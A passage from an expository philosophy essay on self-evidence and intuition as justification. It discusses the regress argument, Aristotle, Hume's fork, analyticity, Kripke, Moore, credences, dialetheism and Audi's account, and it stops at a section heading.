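# Self-Evidence and Intuition as Justification in Philosophy

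## Why some beliefs must be held without argument

A self-evident proposition, following the philosopher Robert Audi's definition, is a true proposition that a person is justified in believing on the basis of an adequate understanding of it. An intuition is a state in which a proposition seems true on reflection, without the person having inferred, perceived or remembered it. A plain example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012), is that a square cannot have five sides; a more contested one is that a person would survive the transplant of her brain into a new body. Philosophers appeal to self-evidence and intuition when they make a claim without arguing for it. Many of them regard intuitions as a main source of evidence in philosophy. *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to* (Pust, 2017) points out that if they are right, the intellectual standing of much philosophy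 depends on whether intuitions are fit to serve as evidence.

A proposition is what a sentence states, and it can be true or false. "It is raining" and "il pleut" state the same proposition. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold for someone who wants to believe truths, but it does not guarantee truth. A person who has read a good forecast is justified in believing that it will rain this week, even if the week turns out dry.

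Three propositions recur in this report. The first is "here is a hand". G. E. Moore held up his hands before an audience and used this as a premise in *Proof of an External World* (1939), his attempt to show that things exist outside our minds. The second is "nothing is red and green all over at once", a stock example of something people can know by thinking about it. The third is the Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick's claim in *Methods of Ethics* that, from the point of view of the universe, "the good of any one individual is of no more importance" than the good of any other, unless there is reason to expect more good in the one case. He found this as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals.

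### The regress of justification

Most beliefs rest on other beliefs. Someone expects the garbage truck tomorrow because tomorrow is Tuesday and the truck comes on Tuesdays. She thinks tomorrow is Tuesday because her phone shows Monday, and she trusts the phone because, as far as she remembers, it has been right before. Each reason is another belief, and we can ask why she holds that one too.

With the three propositions, we run out of answers much sooner. Someone who says "Here is a hand, because I can see it" can be asked how he knows he is not dreaming, and Moore conceded that he could not prove he was awake. Someone who says "Nothing is red and green all over, because a red surface has no part left over to be green" assumes that one part cannot be both colours, which is more or less the claim itself. Defending Sidgwick's principle by saying that it makes no difference whose good is at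 stake only restates the principle.

A chain of reasons must go on forever, return to a reason already used, or stop. The ancient sceptics argued that none of these justifies a belief, and their argument survives in Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. An endless chain gives the argument nowhere to start. In a circle, each claim depends on the other for confirmation. Someone who stops at an assumption deserves no more credence than an opponent who assumes the opposite. Sextus adds that if assuming things helped to prove anything, one could just assume the conclusion. He advised suspending judgement about everything.

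The modern version of the argument, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, explicitly assumes that a person is justified in believing one thing on the basis of another only if they are justified in believing the second thing too. Suppose I predict that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, but I only have a hunch that he has it. My prediction is then unjustified. If every justified belief had to get its justification by inference, a belief P would need a justified belief E1 behind it, E1 would need E2, and so on without end. No finite mind can complete an infinite series of inferences, so nobody would be justified in believing anything.

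Some philosophers add a second requirement, that the person must also be justified in believing that her evidence makes the conclusion likely. A palm reader may be right that the line on Fred's hand is short, but she isn't justified in predicting his death from it, since she has no reason to connect palm lines with length of life. This requirement multiplies the regresses, because the link between the evidence and the conclusion needs support of its own, and so does the link between that support and the first link. Critics think the requirement is too strong, and suspect that its defenders confuse having a justified belief with being able to show that one has it. The regress argument works even without this requirement, because the first one is enough to start a regress.

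### Aristotle's undemonstrated starting points

The oldest full reply is in Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, which answers two rival schools. Both thought that we can know something only by demonstrating it, which means deducing it from premises that are true, more basic than the conclusion and better known. One school concluded that nobody knows anything, since the first premises cannot be demonstrated and so are only suppositions. The other concluded that everything can be demonstrated, provided demonstrations may be circular.

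Aristotle rejected the assumption that all knowledge comes from demonstration. He argued that we do know some things by demonstration, and that to know a conclusion this way we must know the premises it depends on. The series of premises cannot be infinite, so it ends in propositions that depend on no further premises. Nobody can demonstrate these propositions, but we must know them, or we would not know what follows from them.

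Aristotle had two main objections to circular proof. First, a premise has to be better known than what it proves, so if A and B proved each other, each would have to be better known than the other. Second, "if A, then B" and "if B, then A" together yield only "if A, then A", and anyone can prove anything that way.

In the last chapter, Aristotle describes how people come to know the starting points without proof. Perceptions leave memories, many memories of the same thing make up experience, and from experience the mind settles on something general. He compares this to a routed army re-forming as one soldier makes a stand and then another beside him. The state that finally grasps the first premises is *nous*, which his translator G. R. G. Mure renders as "intuition". Intuition in this sense is always true, unlike intuition as defined above, in which something only *seems* true and may be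 false. Aristotle's account explains how people reach starting points, but it gives two people who have reached different ones no obvious way to find out which of them is wrong.

Aristotle did offer a defence of one such principle, that the same thing cannot both be and not be. Some of his contemporaries wanted even this proved. In *Metaphysics* he put their demand down to "want of education", because an educated person knows which things to ask a proof of and which not. He answered them anyway, by asking the objector to say something that has a meaning for himself and for others. If the objector uses "man" to mean one definite thing, he already relies on the difference between being a man and not being one. If he refuses to say anything, there is no argument to answer, and Aristotle compares him to a vegetable. Aristotle also noticed that such people walk round wells instead of into them.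 The reply is strong because all speech and action depend on the principle. It would not work against an egoist, who can think his own good matters more than anyone else's and still speak and act as sensibly as Sidgwick did.

### Foundations, webs and endless chains

Aristotle's position is the ancestor of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately rest on these. The foundational beliefs are non-inferential, meaning that the person does not base them on an argument from other things she believes. "I have a headache" is an ordinary example, since nobody works that out from evidence. The philosopher James Pryor thinks examples like this make a better case for foundations than the regress argument does. This is plausible, because the regress argument proceeds by elimination and so is only as good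 as the case against the alternatives. It also needs the premise that somebody is justified in believing something, because without it Sextus could accept every other step and still suspend judgement.

Coherentists deny that justification passes along a chain from one belief to the next. They hold that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by fitting into the system. They compare this with agreeing witnesses in court, whose combined testimony can support a verdict that no single witness could support alone. The main objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* is that a system may be coherent and have nothing to do with the world. Incompatible systems may also be equally coherent. Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience.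 Other philosophers often then classify them as weak foundationalists, who still face the question of what entitles anyone to a starting point.

Infinitists accept the endless chain of reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, they grant that every chain anyone has actually recited comes to an end, but they deny that any reason is immune to challenge and think it arbitrary to refuse a further reason once challenged. The thinker need not run through the whole series, as long as another reason is available whenever somebody asks. The idea is less implausible than it sounds, because people do seem to have infinitely many justified beliefs in some sense (2 is greater than 1, 3 is greater than 1, and so on). But having endless beliefs about numbers does not show that anyone has an endless supply of fresh reasons for "here is a hand". Infinitism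 had hardly any defenders before Peter Klein took it up in 1998, and it remains a minority view.

Foundationalism seems the most natural account of how people actually reason, but the regress argument supports it less than it may appear to. At most, the argument shows that *some* beliefs need no argument. It does not show which ones, so a philosopher who moves from "proofs must stop somewhere" to "so I may stop here" still has to show that the belief in question is one of them. These beliefs also don't have to be self-evident. BonJour (1978) quotes a statement of the argument that requires only that their justification not come from other beliefs. "I have a headache" meets that condition, though nobody could learn that it is true just by understanding the sentence.

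Beliefs held without argument need not be beyond revision. Aristotle thought the conviction of real science should be unshakable, but many philosophers now settle for prima facie justification, which holds unless something defeats it. If a wall looks red to me, I have prima facie justification for believing that it is red. If I then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, I have a defeater, a reason that removes that justification. This is an undercutting defeater, because it leaves open what colour the wall is but means that the wall's appearance no longer counts for much. A reliable report that the painters used white would be a defeater of another kind, since it is evidence that the belief is false.

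A priori justification, which does not rely on sense experience for evidence, can be lost in the same way. The usual example of a belief justified a priori is that nothing is red and green all over at once. A person may need sight to learn what red and green are, but once she has the ideas, she does not need to examine objects to justify the belief. A priori justification is also fallible. Kant thought he knew a priori that every event has a cause, and he may well have been justified, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* notes that many physicists now believe some subatomic events are truly random. A mathematician who has checked each line of a proof can lose her justification for believing its conclusion if experts tell her the proof probably contains a mistake.

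Being a priori is different from being necessary, though the two are easily confused. A necessary truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4, could not have been false. Calling a truth a priori describes how somebody can come to be justified in believing it. Some truths have only one of these properties. Many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H2O, but it took chemistry to find that out. "I am here now" is a priori but not necessary, since I can know it is true whenever I say it, whatever my senses tell me, even though I might easily have been somewhere else.

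### Self-evident, obvious, certain, unprovable, widely believed

People who call a claim self-evident often mean one of four other things, and many bad arguments come from switching between these meanings.

Bedke explains in *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2026) that obviousness varies from person to person, but self-evidence does not. It is obvious that a heavy object will fall when I drop it, but this is not self-evident, because we learned it from experience. Audi gives an example of a proposition that is self-evident but not immediately obvious to most people: if p entails q, q entails r, r entails s, and s is false, then p is false. Anyone who understands this proposition can see that it is true, but most people have to work through it slowly.

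The same example shows that a self-evident proposition can be provable, since a logic student can derive it in a few lines. Some older moral philosophers confused being self-evident with being unprovable. Richard Price, in the eighteenth century, called self-evident truths incapable of proof, but the definition implies only that they do not *need* proof. A proposition can also be unprovable without being self-evident, obvious, certain or widely believed. One example is the claim that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died. Either it or its denial is true, but nobody will ever be able to prove which.

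A proposition is certain for someone when her grounds leave no room for reasonable doubt. "I have a headache" can be certain for the sufferer even if no one else believes it. Moore claimed the same certainty about his hands. He thought it absurd to say that he only believed they were there, and he didn't think it mattered that he couldn't prove it: "I can know things, which I cannot prove". Yet "here is a hand" is not self-evident, because someone who hears it over the telephone can understand it without knowing whether the speaker is holding up a hand.

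Sidgwick was suspicious of wide agreement as a sign that a belief is self-evident. Almost everyone accepts that one ought to keep promises and tell the truth. He did not deny this, but on reflection these rules seemed to him to need some justification, and he thought custom and general consent had given such maxims "a merely illusory air of self-evidence".

But W. D. Ross, who wrote on the same questions a generation later, thought it self-evident that there is a duty to keep promises, though one that weightier duties can override. Both men were careful and had considered the matter for years. If either offers a further premise to settle the disagreement, the other can ask why he should accept it. If either says that he simply sees that he is right, the other can, as Sextus pointed out, assume the opposite. Critics of intuition say, in Pust's summary, that it is unverifiable, unreliable or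 scientifically unacceptable. Its defenders reply that it differs from perception and may still serve as a foundation. The question is when "it is self-evident" or "it seems true" gives anyone a reason to believe a claim, and how a person to whom it does not seem true may reasonably respond.

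## When a claim can be denied without contradiction

The quickest way to answer someone who rejects a supposedly self-evident claim is to show that they have contradicted themselves, since this avoids comparing intuitions. A formal contradiction is a claim of the form "p and not-p", such as "it is raining and it is not raining", or a claim that entails one by logic alone. Few philosophical disputes end this way, because people can deny most of the claims philosophers call self-evident without contradicting themselves.

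### Hume's fork

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), divided everything people reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Philosophers now call this division Hume's fork. Relations of ideas include arithmetic and geometry. We can discover just by thinking that three times five is half of thirty, and Euclid's theorems would hold even if nature contained no circles or triangles. Matters of fact include whether the sun will rise tomorrow and whether bread is nourishing. Hume's test was that the contrary of a matter of fact "can never imply a contradiction". "The sun will not rise tomorrow" makes as much sense as "the sun will rise tomorrow", so nobody can prove it false by reasoning alone.

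Hume also held that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. We can picture a golden mountain, so there could be one. Millican (2017), in *Hume's Fork, and his Theory of Relations*, argues that Hume did not accept the reverse, that whatever we cannot conceive is impossible. A blind man cannot conceive of colours, yet colours are possible. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a hard case for the principle Hume did accept. When Millican wrote, nobody had proved or refuted it. People could apparently conceive of its being true and of its being false, though one of the two had to be impossible. Millican suggests that they only understood the words. To conceive clearly of its being false, someone would need an actual even number that is not the sum of two primes. This is a fair reply, but it means that conceiving saves little work in finding out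 what is possible.

According to Millican, Hume's fork treats three questions as one: whether denying a claim involves a contradiction, whether someone can know the claim without consulting experience, and whether it could have been false. Hume expected the answers to go together, and in easy cases they do.

### Bachelors and colours

"Some bachelor is married" does not look like "p and not-p". The German logician Gottlob Frege supplied the missing step, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) explains. We replace defined words with their definitions and see what logic makes of the result:

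1. Some bachelor is married.
2. Some unmarried man is married.
3. Someone is a man, is not married, and is married.

Line 3 contains "p and not-p", where p is "he is married". If we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", the opposite claim, "no bachelor is married", becomes "no unmarried man is married". This is a truth of logic, meaning it stays true whatever we put in place of "man" and "married". A sentence that we can turn into a truth of logic in this way is analytic.

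Now take "something is red all over and green all over". Its form, "something is F and G", isn't contradictory, since many sentences of that form are true, such as "some coin is round and small". Any contradiction would have to come from the definitions of "red" and "green". If we define red as the colour of ripe tomatoes and green as the colour of grass, neither definition contains a "not" that could produce one. We could get a contradiction by defining red as "a colour that isn't green, blue, yellow" and so on. But we would put "not green" in the definition and leave out "not round" because we already believed that nothing could be both red and green, so the definition wouldn't support that belief.

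Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to find a contradiction in the claim that one place has two colours at once. He needed one because, as Speaks (2007) explains in *Color incompatibility and predicates of degree*, he had sorted all meaningful propositions in the *Tractatus* (1921) into truths of logic, contradictions, and propositions that could be true or false, so nothing could be impossible without being contradictory. He therefore called two colours at one place "logically impossible" and, in the Wittgenstein Project's text, compared them to a particle's being in two places at once. Frank Ramsey objected that this only moved the problem into physics, since "this particle is in two places" isn't of the form "p and not-p" either. By 1929, according to *Logic and Phenomenology*, Wittgenstein had come to think that nobody can analyse "this is of two colours" into a formal contradiction.

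*Is Colour incompatibility analytic?* (2023) examines whether colour incompatibility is analytic after all, as it is analytic that bachelors are unmarried. Millican instead suggests loosening the idea of a contradiction. If it is intuitively certain that nothing is both uniformly yellow and dark grey, then anyone who denies it implies a contradiction, because its truth follows intuitively from anything at all. Millican admits some regret at losing the simpler, formal idea. I think the loss is serious for anyone who wants to settle an argument, because both sides can check a formal contradiction. In the loose sense, Sidgwick could accuse every egoist of contradicting himself, and an egoist who felt equally certain could accuse Sidgwick of the same thing.

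### Kant's third category

Claims like the one about colours fit a category that Immanuel Kant called synthetic a priori. He called a judgement analytic if the concept of its subject already contains its predicate, as "body" contains "takes up space". "All bodies are heavy" adds something to the concept, so it is synthetic. We learn most synthetic truths from experience, but Kant thought that some were a priori, meaning that they could be known without relying on experience. His example was 7 + 5 = 12. However closely you examine the thought of adding 7 to 5, he argued, you will not find 12 in it, so the mind has to put them together. He thought that geometry, ethics and the foundations of physics also contained synthetic a priori truths.

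"Nothing is red and green all over" seems to be synthetic a priori, since it can be known without experience and does not follow from definitions. But calling it synthetic a priori does not explain how anyone knows it. Lugg (2015) notes that philosophers have not generally accepted that colour incompatibility is synthetic a priori, because they find it hard to believe that anyone can know about the world before examining it. Frege rejected even Kant's view that arithmetic is synthetic a priori, and tried to derive arithmetic from logic and definitions.

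### Quine and the three-year-old adult

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, doubted that there was any real distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, because he found that attempts to explain "analytic" were circular. One attempt relies on synonyms, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried man", and so must explain what makes two expressions mean the same. A dictionary can't explain this, because its author only reports that people already use the words that way. We could instead call two expressions synonymous if swapping them in any sentence never makes a truth false, but this test works only if the sentences include ones with "necessarily". Without those, if every creature with a heart also has a kidney, we can swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" in ordinary descriptions of animals, even though they differ in meaning. Sentences like "necessarily, every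 creature with a heart has a heart" do tell them apart, but "necessarily" applies only to analytic statements, so the explanation already relies on the idea of analyticity.

Quine said he did not know whether "everything green is extended" was analytic. He thought he understood "green" and "extended" well enough, so he blamed his uncertainty on the word "analytic". He also argued that we can keep any belief if we change enough of the others, and that no statement is immune to revision. Some people had even proposed giving up the logical law "p or not-p" to simplify quantum mechanics.

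Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, replied with two conversations. In one, a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We don't believe him, but if the child expounded the theory and answered our questions, we would have to admit that he was right. In the other, a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult. He doesn't mean that the child is sensible for his age, or fully grown through some freak of nature. We don't understand what he is claiming, and we can't imagine what he could show us. Grice and Strawson concluded that we can explain logical impossibility by the difference between not believing a claim and not understanding it, without relying on Quine's circle of terms.

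They also had an answer about revision. People might one day reject the sentence "no bachelor is married", but if they did so because they had started using "bachelor" for anyone who lives alone, they would have changed the meaning of the word and not their opinion about bachelors. The trouble with "everything green is extended" doesn't come from the word "analytic", because we hesitate as much over whether the sentence is *true* as over whether it is analytic, since we aren't sure whether a point of green light counts as extended.

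This seems to me enough to save the clear cases. Quine showed that philosophers had not defined "analytic" in independent terms, but people use many words well without such a definition. The unclear cases are harder. Millican gives the example of "hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", which began as a discovery and is now arguably part of what "hydrogen" means. We also understand an egoist who says that only his own good matters, even if we think he is badly wrong. A philosopher who accuses an opponent of contradicting himself needs definitions that the opponent accepts, and on most contested questions the definitions are part of the dispute.

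### Why water could not have been anything else

No one could find a contradiction in "water is not H2O" by reflecting on the meanings of the words. Yet many philosophers hold that the statement could not have been true. Their argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*.

He began from the way we talk about what might have happened. When we say "Aristotle might never have taught Alexander", we are still talking about the same man, in circumstances that did not arise. In the same way, "water" picks out the same stuff, H2O, whether we are describing the actual world or an imaginary one. If we imagine a planet whose rivers contain a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up, we have imagined something *like* water, not water with a different make-up. So there is no possible situation in which water is not H2O.

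Hume's fork includes the questions of whether someone can know a claim without experience and whether the claim could have been false. If Kripke is right, the answer to one does not settle the answer to the other. Millican defends Hume using the similar case of Hesperus and Phosphorus, ancient names for the evening star and the morning star, which both turned out to be the planet Venus. Venus could not have been a different thing from itself. But Hume was classifying thoughts, and if someone thinks of Venus in two ways without knowing that both are of Venus, her ideas do not guarantee that Hesperus is Phosphorus. I find this defence of Hume convincing, but it limits what we can learn from the fork. When we find no contradiction in a claim, we learn only that our ideas do not rule it out, not that it could have been true.

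### Coherent denials that are still unreasonable

A denial is coherent if it involves no formal contradiction, even after we substitute definitions. To be rational, it must also be reasonable given the person's evidence. Hume thought that "the sun will not rise tomorrow" was consistent, but also that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. A sceptic who denies that there is an external world also avoids contradiction.

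Some consistent claims cannot be true if the speaker believes them. Moore noticed the oddity of saying "it is raining and I do not believe it". This could easily be true, since it often rains without my noticing. There is also nothing odd about saying "it is raining and Moore does not believe it". But if I believe the whole of the first sentence, I believe that it is raining, which makes its second half false.

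"I do not exist" is similar. It is false whenever anyone thinks it, yet my parents might never have met. Millican makes the same point about Descartes's "I am thinking", which I cannot doubt while I think it, though I might have been unconscious or dead. (Textbook logic does treat "Ann does not exist" as a contradiction, but only because it assumes that every name refers to something.)

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that he will be the one in agony and that it will hurt just as much as on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as anyone would. He has no false beliefs and has not contradicted himself. Parfit thought him plainly irrational, because the day of the week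 is no reason to care less about a pain.

Hume would have disagreed. In his *Treatise* he held that preferences are not contrary to reason unless they depend on a mistake, such as a false belief, and he applied this even to someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Sharon Street defended the man in more detail in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argued that if we fill in the story so that all his attitudes fit together, he becomes a creature very unlike us, and it is much less clear that he is making a mistake. If Parfit is right, rationality requires more than consistency. But his main evidence is that the man *seems* irrational, so anyone who doesn't share that intuition has little reason to accept his conclusion.

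### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore used the difference between contradictory and consistent denials against philosophers who wanted to define goodness. If "good" just meant "pleasant", then "is pleasure good?" would be as empty a question as "is pleasure pleasant?" But a person who understands both words can wonder whether pleasure is good, and can deny that it is without being confused like someone who denies that bachelors are unmarried. Moore argued that the same is true of any proposed definition, and concluded that "good" does not have one.

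One objection is that a correct definition may be hard to recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the paradox of analysis. If "brother" means "male sibling", then "brothers are male siblings" should be no more informative than "brothers are brothers". Yet philosophers' analyses are often informative, and people have to study them before accepting them. So even if a question feels open, the two words may still mean the same thing. Another objection draws on Kripke's examples. "Is water H2O?" was an open question for centuries, although water was H2O all along. Perhaps goodness is pleasure in the same way, even though "good" does not mean "pleasant".

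Moore's argument still has some force against anyone who tries to settle what is good by definition. A hedonist can't refute people who deny that pleasure is good by telling them that they have misunderstood the word. He needs some other reason, and if he says that the goodness of pleasure is self-evident, he is relying on intuition. Moore thought that an open question could still have a right answer. He believed that some things were good and that we could know this without proof.

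### Starting at 0.99 and starting at 0.01

So far I have treated belief as all or nothing. Many philosophers prefer to work with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. No credence is below 0, truths of logic get 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each. Suppose that Ann and Bill disagree about whether there is life on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons:

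| Claim | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| There is life on Europa | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| There is no life on Europa | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| There is life on Europa or there isn't | 1 | 1 |
| There is life on Europa and there isn't | 0 | 0 |

Both are coherent. The axioms fix their credences in the last two claims, but allow any credence in the first as long as it and their credence in the second add up to 1. If Ann had a credence of 0.99 in the first and 0.20 in the second, she would be incoherent and could lose money. She would think it fair to pay 99p for a ticket worth £1 if there is life, and 20p for a ticket worth £1 if there isn't. If she bought both, she would spend £1.19 on tickets that are certain to pay exactly £1 in total.

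Evidence can bring Ann's and Bill's credences closer together. Suppose a probe finds a chemical that they agree is ten times as likely to be present if there is life as if there is not. Bill's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a credence of about 0.09. After three independent findings of that strength, his credence is about 0.91 and Ann's is above 0.999. But no probe could find such evidence about whether one person's good matters as much as another's, so people who start with very different credences on a question like that may continue to disagree.

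Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires anything beyond coherence. On the most permissive view, any coherent starting point is reasonable. More moderate views rule out the extremes but hold that the same evidence might make any degree of confidence from 0.3 to 0.6 reasonable. Defenders of these views often follow William James, who pointed out that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that people may reasonably differ in how much they care about each.

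On strict views, a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a claim. Roger White, in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), asked what would be wrong with taking a pill that gave you one of two beliefs at random, if your evidence allowed either. That seems a bad way to form a belief. But defenders of strict views need to say what credences people should start with, and the obvious answer, to give every possibility equal credence, gives different results depending on how we count them. Life gets 1/2 if the possibilities are life and no life, but 2/3 if they are no life, only microbes, and something larger.

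A coherence requirement can also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard theories of confirmation treat the truths of logic and mathematics as certain. A student who is 90 per cent sure of a theorem she hasn't yet proved is therefore incoherent, though she is probably being sensible. Frege was not unreasonable to trust an axiom that Russell later showed to be contradictory. A contradiction counts against a person's rationality mainly when she is in a position to notice it.

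### Denying the law of non-contradiction

Everything above assumes that a contradiction is a decisive objection. Aristotle states the law of non-contradiction in Book IV of the *Metaphysics*, where he holds that the same thing cannot both have and lack the same property at the same time and in the same respect. A road that is wet at noon and dry at midnight does not violate the law. We cannot refute someone who rejects the law by showing that he contradicts himself, because he doesn't think every contradiction is a decisive objection.

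Aristotle defended the law of non-contradiction by arguing that anyone who says something definite already relies on it. He added that if every contradiction were true, the same thing would be a man, a warship and a wall. Both arguments work well against somebody who accepts *all* contradictions. The philosopher Graham Priest accepts only some of them, a position called dialetheism. He can mean something definite by "man", and avoid walking into wells like everyone else, because he doesn't think that men or wells involve true contradictions.

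Priest's best-known example is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". If it is true, then what it says is the case, so it is not true. If it is not true, then that is what it says, so it is true. Most logicians try to block this reasoning, for example with a rule that a language can't be used to describe the truth of its own sentences. Priest thinks these restrictions are artificial and that we should accept the conclusion that the sentence is both true and not true.

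The standard objection to true contradictions is that a single one would make everything true. Suppose p and not-p are both true. Since p is true, "p or the moon is made of cheese" is true. But not-p is also true, which seems to rule out p, so the moon is made of cheese. Priest rejects the last step. In his logic a sentence can be true, false, or both. If p is both, "p or the moon is made of cheese" is true because p is, and the truth of not-p doesn't rule out p, so it does not follow that the moon is made of cheese. As a result, the ordinary inference "one or the other, not this one, so that one" is no longer valid in every case.

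David Lewis declined to argue with Priest because he thought any premise he could use would be less certain than the law of non-contradiction itself. This may be reasonable, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the law. I think most people are justified in rejecting dialetheism, since the liar sentence is strange enough that we should suspect a mistake in our idea of truth before we give up the law. But that is a judgement about which theory has the less serious drawbacks, and Priest has made the same comparison and reached the opposite conclusion.

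The table lists the denials discussed in this section, with one row for Moore's hand and one for Sidgwick's principle.

| Denial | Contradictory? | Impossible? | Irrational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some bachelor is married | Yes, after substituting the definition | Yes | Yes, for anyone who knows the word |
| The sun will not rise tomorrow | No | No | Yes, given our experience |
| Something is red and green all over | No formal contradiction found | Apparently | Apparently |
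| Water is not H2O | No | Yes, if Kripke is right | Now, yes; before modern chemistry, no |
| There is no hand here (said while looking at one) | No | No | Yes for Moore; sceptics disagree |
| It is raining and I do not believe it | No | No | Yes, since believing it makes it false |
| I do not exist | No, unless we assume that every name refers | No | Yes, since it is false whenever anyone thinks it |
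| Pain on a future Tuesday gives me no reason to avoid it | No | Disputed | Yes for Parfit; Street disagrees |
| Pleasure is not good | No, if Moore is right | Disputed | Disputed |
| My good matters more than anyone else's | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| There is no life on Europa | No | No | Depends on the evidence and, on permissive views, on where one starts |
| Some contradictions are true | Yes in standard logic; Priest does not count this against it | Yes in standard logic; Priest disagrees | Most philosophers think so; Priest disagrees |

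## Self-evidence as knowledge through understanding

Competent people can understand a proposition that is said to be self-evident and still not believe it. Sidgwick and Moore both rejected principles that Ross accepted, on which breaking a promise counts as wrong apart from its consequences, and nobody thinks they did so because they didn't know what a promise was. Such disagreements should not arise on an older view of self-evidence, which holds that people believe a self-evident proposition as soon as they understand it. Thomas Reid, who drew up a list of first principles in the eighteenth century, held this view, and according to Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, the classic moral intuitionists tended to hold it too.

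### Audi's definition

Audi keeps the link between self-evidence and understanding but drops the idea that understanding compels belief. On his definition, an adequate understanding of a self-evident truth is enough to justify a person in believing it, and if she believes it on the basis of that understanding, she knows it.

The first condition concerns the justification a person has, whether or not she uses it. A detective can have enough evidence to convict the butler and still not believe that he did it. The second condition concerns what the belief is based on. A pupil who understands a proposition but believes it only because his teacher told him to does not know it through that understanding.

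A person can know a self-evident proposition without knowing that it is self-evident. In *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence*, Dabbagh (2018) gives the example of young children, who know simple truths of arithmetic but have no concept of self-evidence. So if Audi is right, Ross could have known that there is a duty to keep promises even if he could not show Sidgwick that this was self-evident.

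On this definition, a self-evident proposition need not be obvious or unprovable. It also need not compel belief, because other considerations can lead someone who has a justification for believing it not to believe it. Audi (2018), in *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification*, accepts that people can rationally dispute a self-evident proposition. A philosopher persuaded that all moral claims are false will deny that pleasure is better than agony, however well she understands the proposition.

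### My father's son-in-law

One of Audi's examples is "the mother-in-law of my father's son-in-law is my mother". Most people lose the thread on first hearing it and have to take it in stages:

1. My father's son-in-law is the husband of one of his daughters.
2. That man's mother-in-law is his wife's mother.
3. His wife is my sister, or me.
4. So his mother-in-law is my sister's mother or mine, and either way she is my mother.

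Step 4 contains a mistake. If my father had a daughter with another woman, her husband is also my father's son-in-law, but the husband's mother-in-law is not my mother. The sentence is true only if we add that my father's children all have the same mother. Only truths can be self-evident, so the sentence as it stands is not self-evident, although it can seem so even to someone who has worked through it carefully.

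The example also raises a difficulty for Audi's claim that we can know such things non-inferentially, because the four steps look very much like an inference. He answers that we may need to reflect in order to understand a proposition, and that this doesn't turn the belief into a conclusion from premises. On his view, we use the steps to work out what the sentence claims, and once we understand it we need no further reason to accept it. This is plausible for short sentences, but it is hard to say how far it extends. Someone who multiplies 74 by 23 and gets 1,702 also uses only her understanding of numbers, but few people would call the answer self-evident.

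Audi calls a proposition immediately self-evident if normal adults readily see that it is true, as they do with "all vixens are female". It is mediately self-evident if they can see this only by reflecting on it. His example is that if there have never been any siblings, there have never been any first cousins. (First cousins are the children of siblings.)

Audi also distinguishes hard from soft self-evidence. A hard self-evident proposition has four marks: no other proposition is better justified, people understand it without reflection, nothing can defeat the justification for it, and anyone who understands it cannot help believing it. A soft one has none of these. Dabbagh suggests there must be a scale between the two, since a proposition could have some of the marks and lack others. Audi finds hard cases mostly in logic and mathematics and puts Ross's duties near the soft end. He thinks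 Ross was wrong to compare moral principles with mathematical axioms.

Audi's notion of self-evidence makes the claim that moral principles are self-evident much easier to defend, but also weaker. *Challenges to Audi's Ethical Intuitionism* (2002) observes that Audi deals well with the standard problems for intuitionists mainly because his notion commits him to so little. If a principle can be self-evident even when thoughtful people doubt it, perhaps reasonably, then calling it self-evident does not imply that they should stop doubting it.

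### What adequate understanding takes

Audi's definition depends almost entirely on what counts as "adequate" understanding. Audi argues that understanding a sentence as any competent speaker does is not enough to justify believing it. *Toward a Theory of the A Priori* lists nine factors that bear on whether someone's understanding is adequate. The table lists them in plainer words, with Ross's principle about promises as an illustration.

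| Ability | With "there is a duty to keep promises, which weightier duties can override" |
|---|---|
| Applying the claim to a range of cases | Seeing that it covers a promise to a dying friend |
| Rejecting false equivalents | Seeing that "never break a promise" says something else |
| Explaining it | Saying what makes a promise different from a prediction |
| Grasping its logic | Seeing that if I promised to come, I have some duty to come |
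| Knowing what would support it | Seeing why a case of harmless promise-breaking is relevant |
| Telling it apart from similar claims | Separating it from the duty not to lie |
| Translating it | Putting it in other words or another language |
| Meeting objections | Answering someone who asks about promises made under threat |
| Holding it in mind | Considering the whole claim at once |

These abilities come in degrees, and a person can have them without accepting the principle. Sidgwick had all of them. So on Audi's account, if Ross's principle is self-evident, Sidgwick had enough justification to believe it but did not use that justification.

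### Ginet's rhombus

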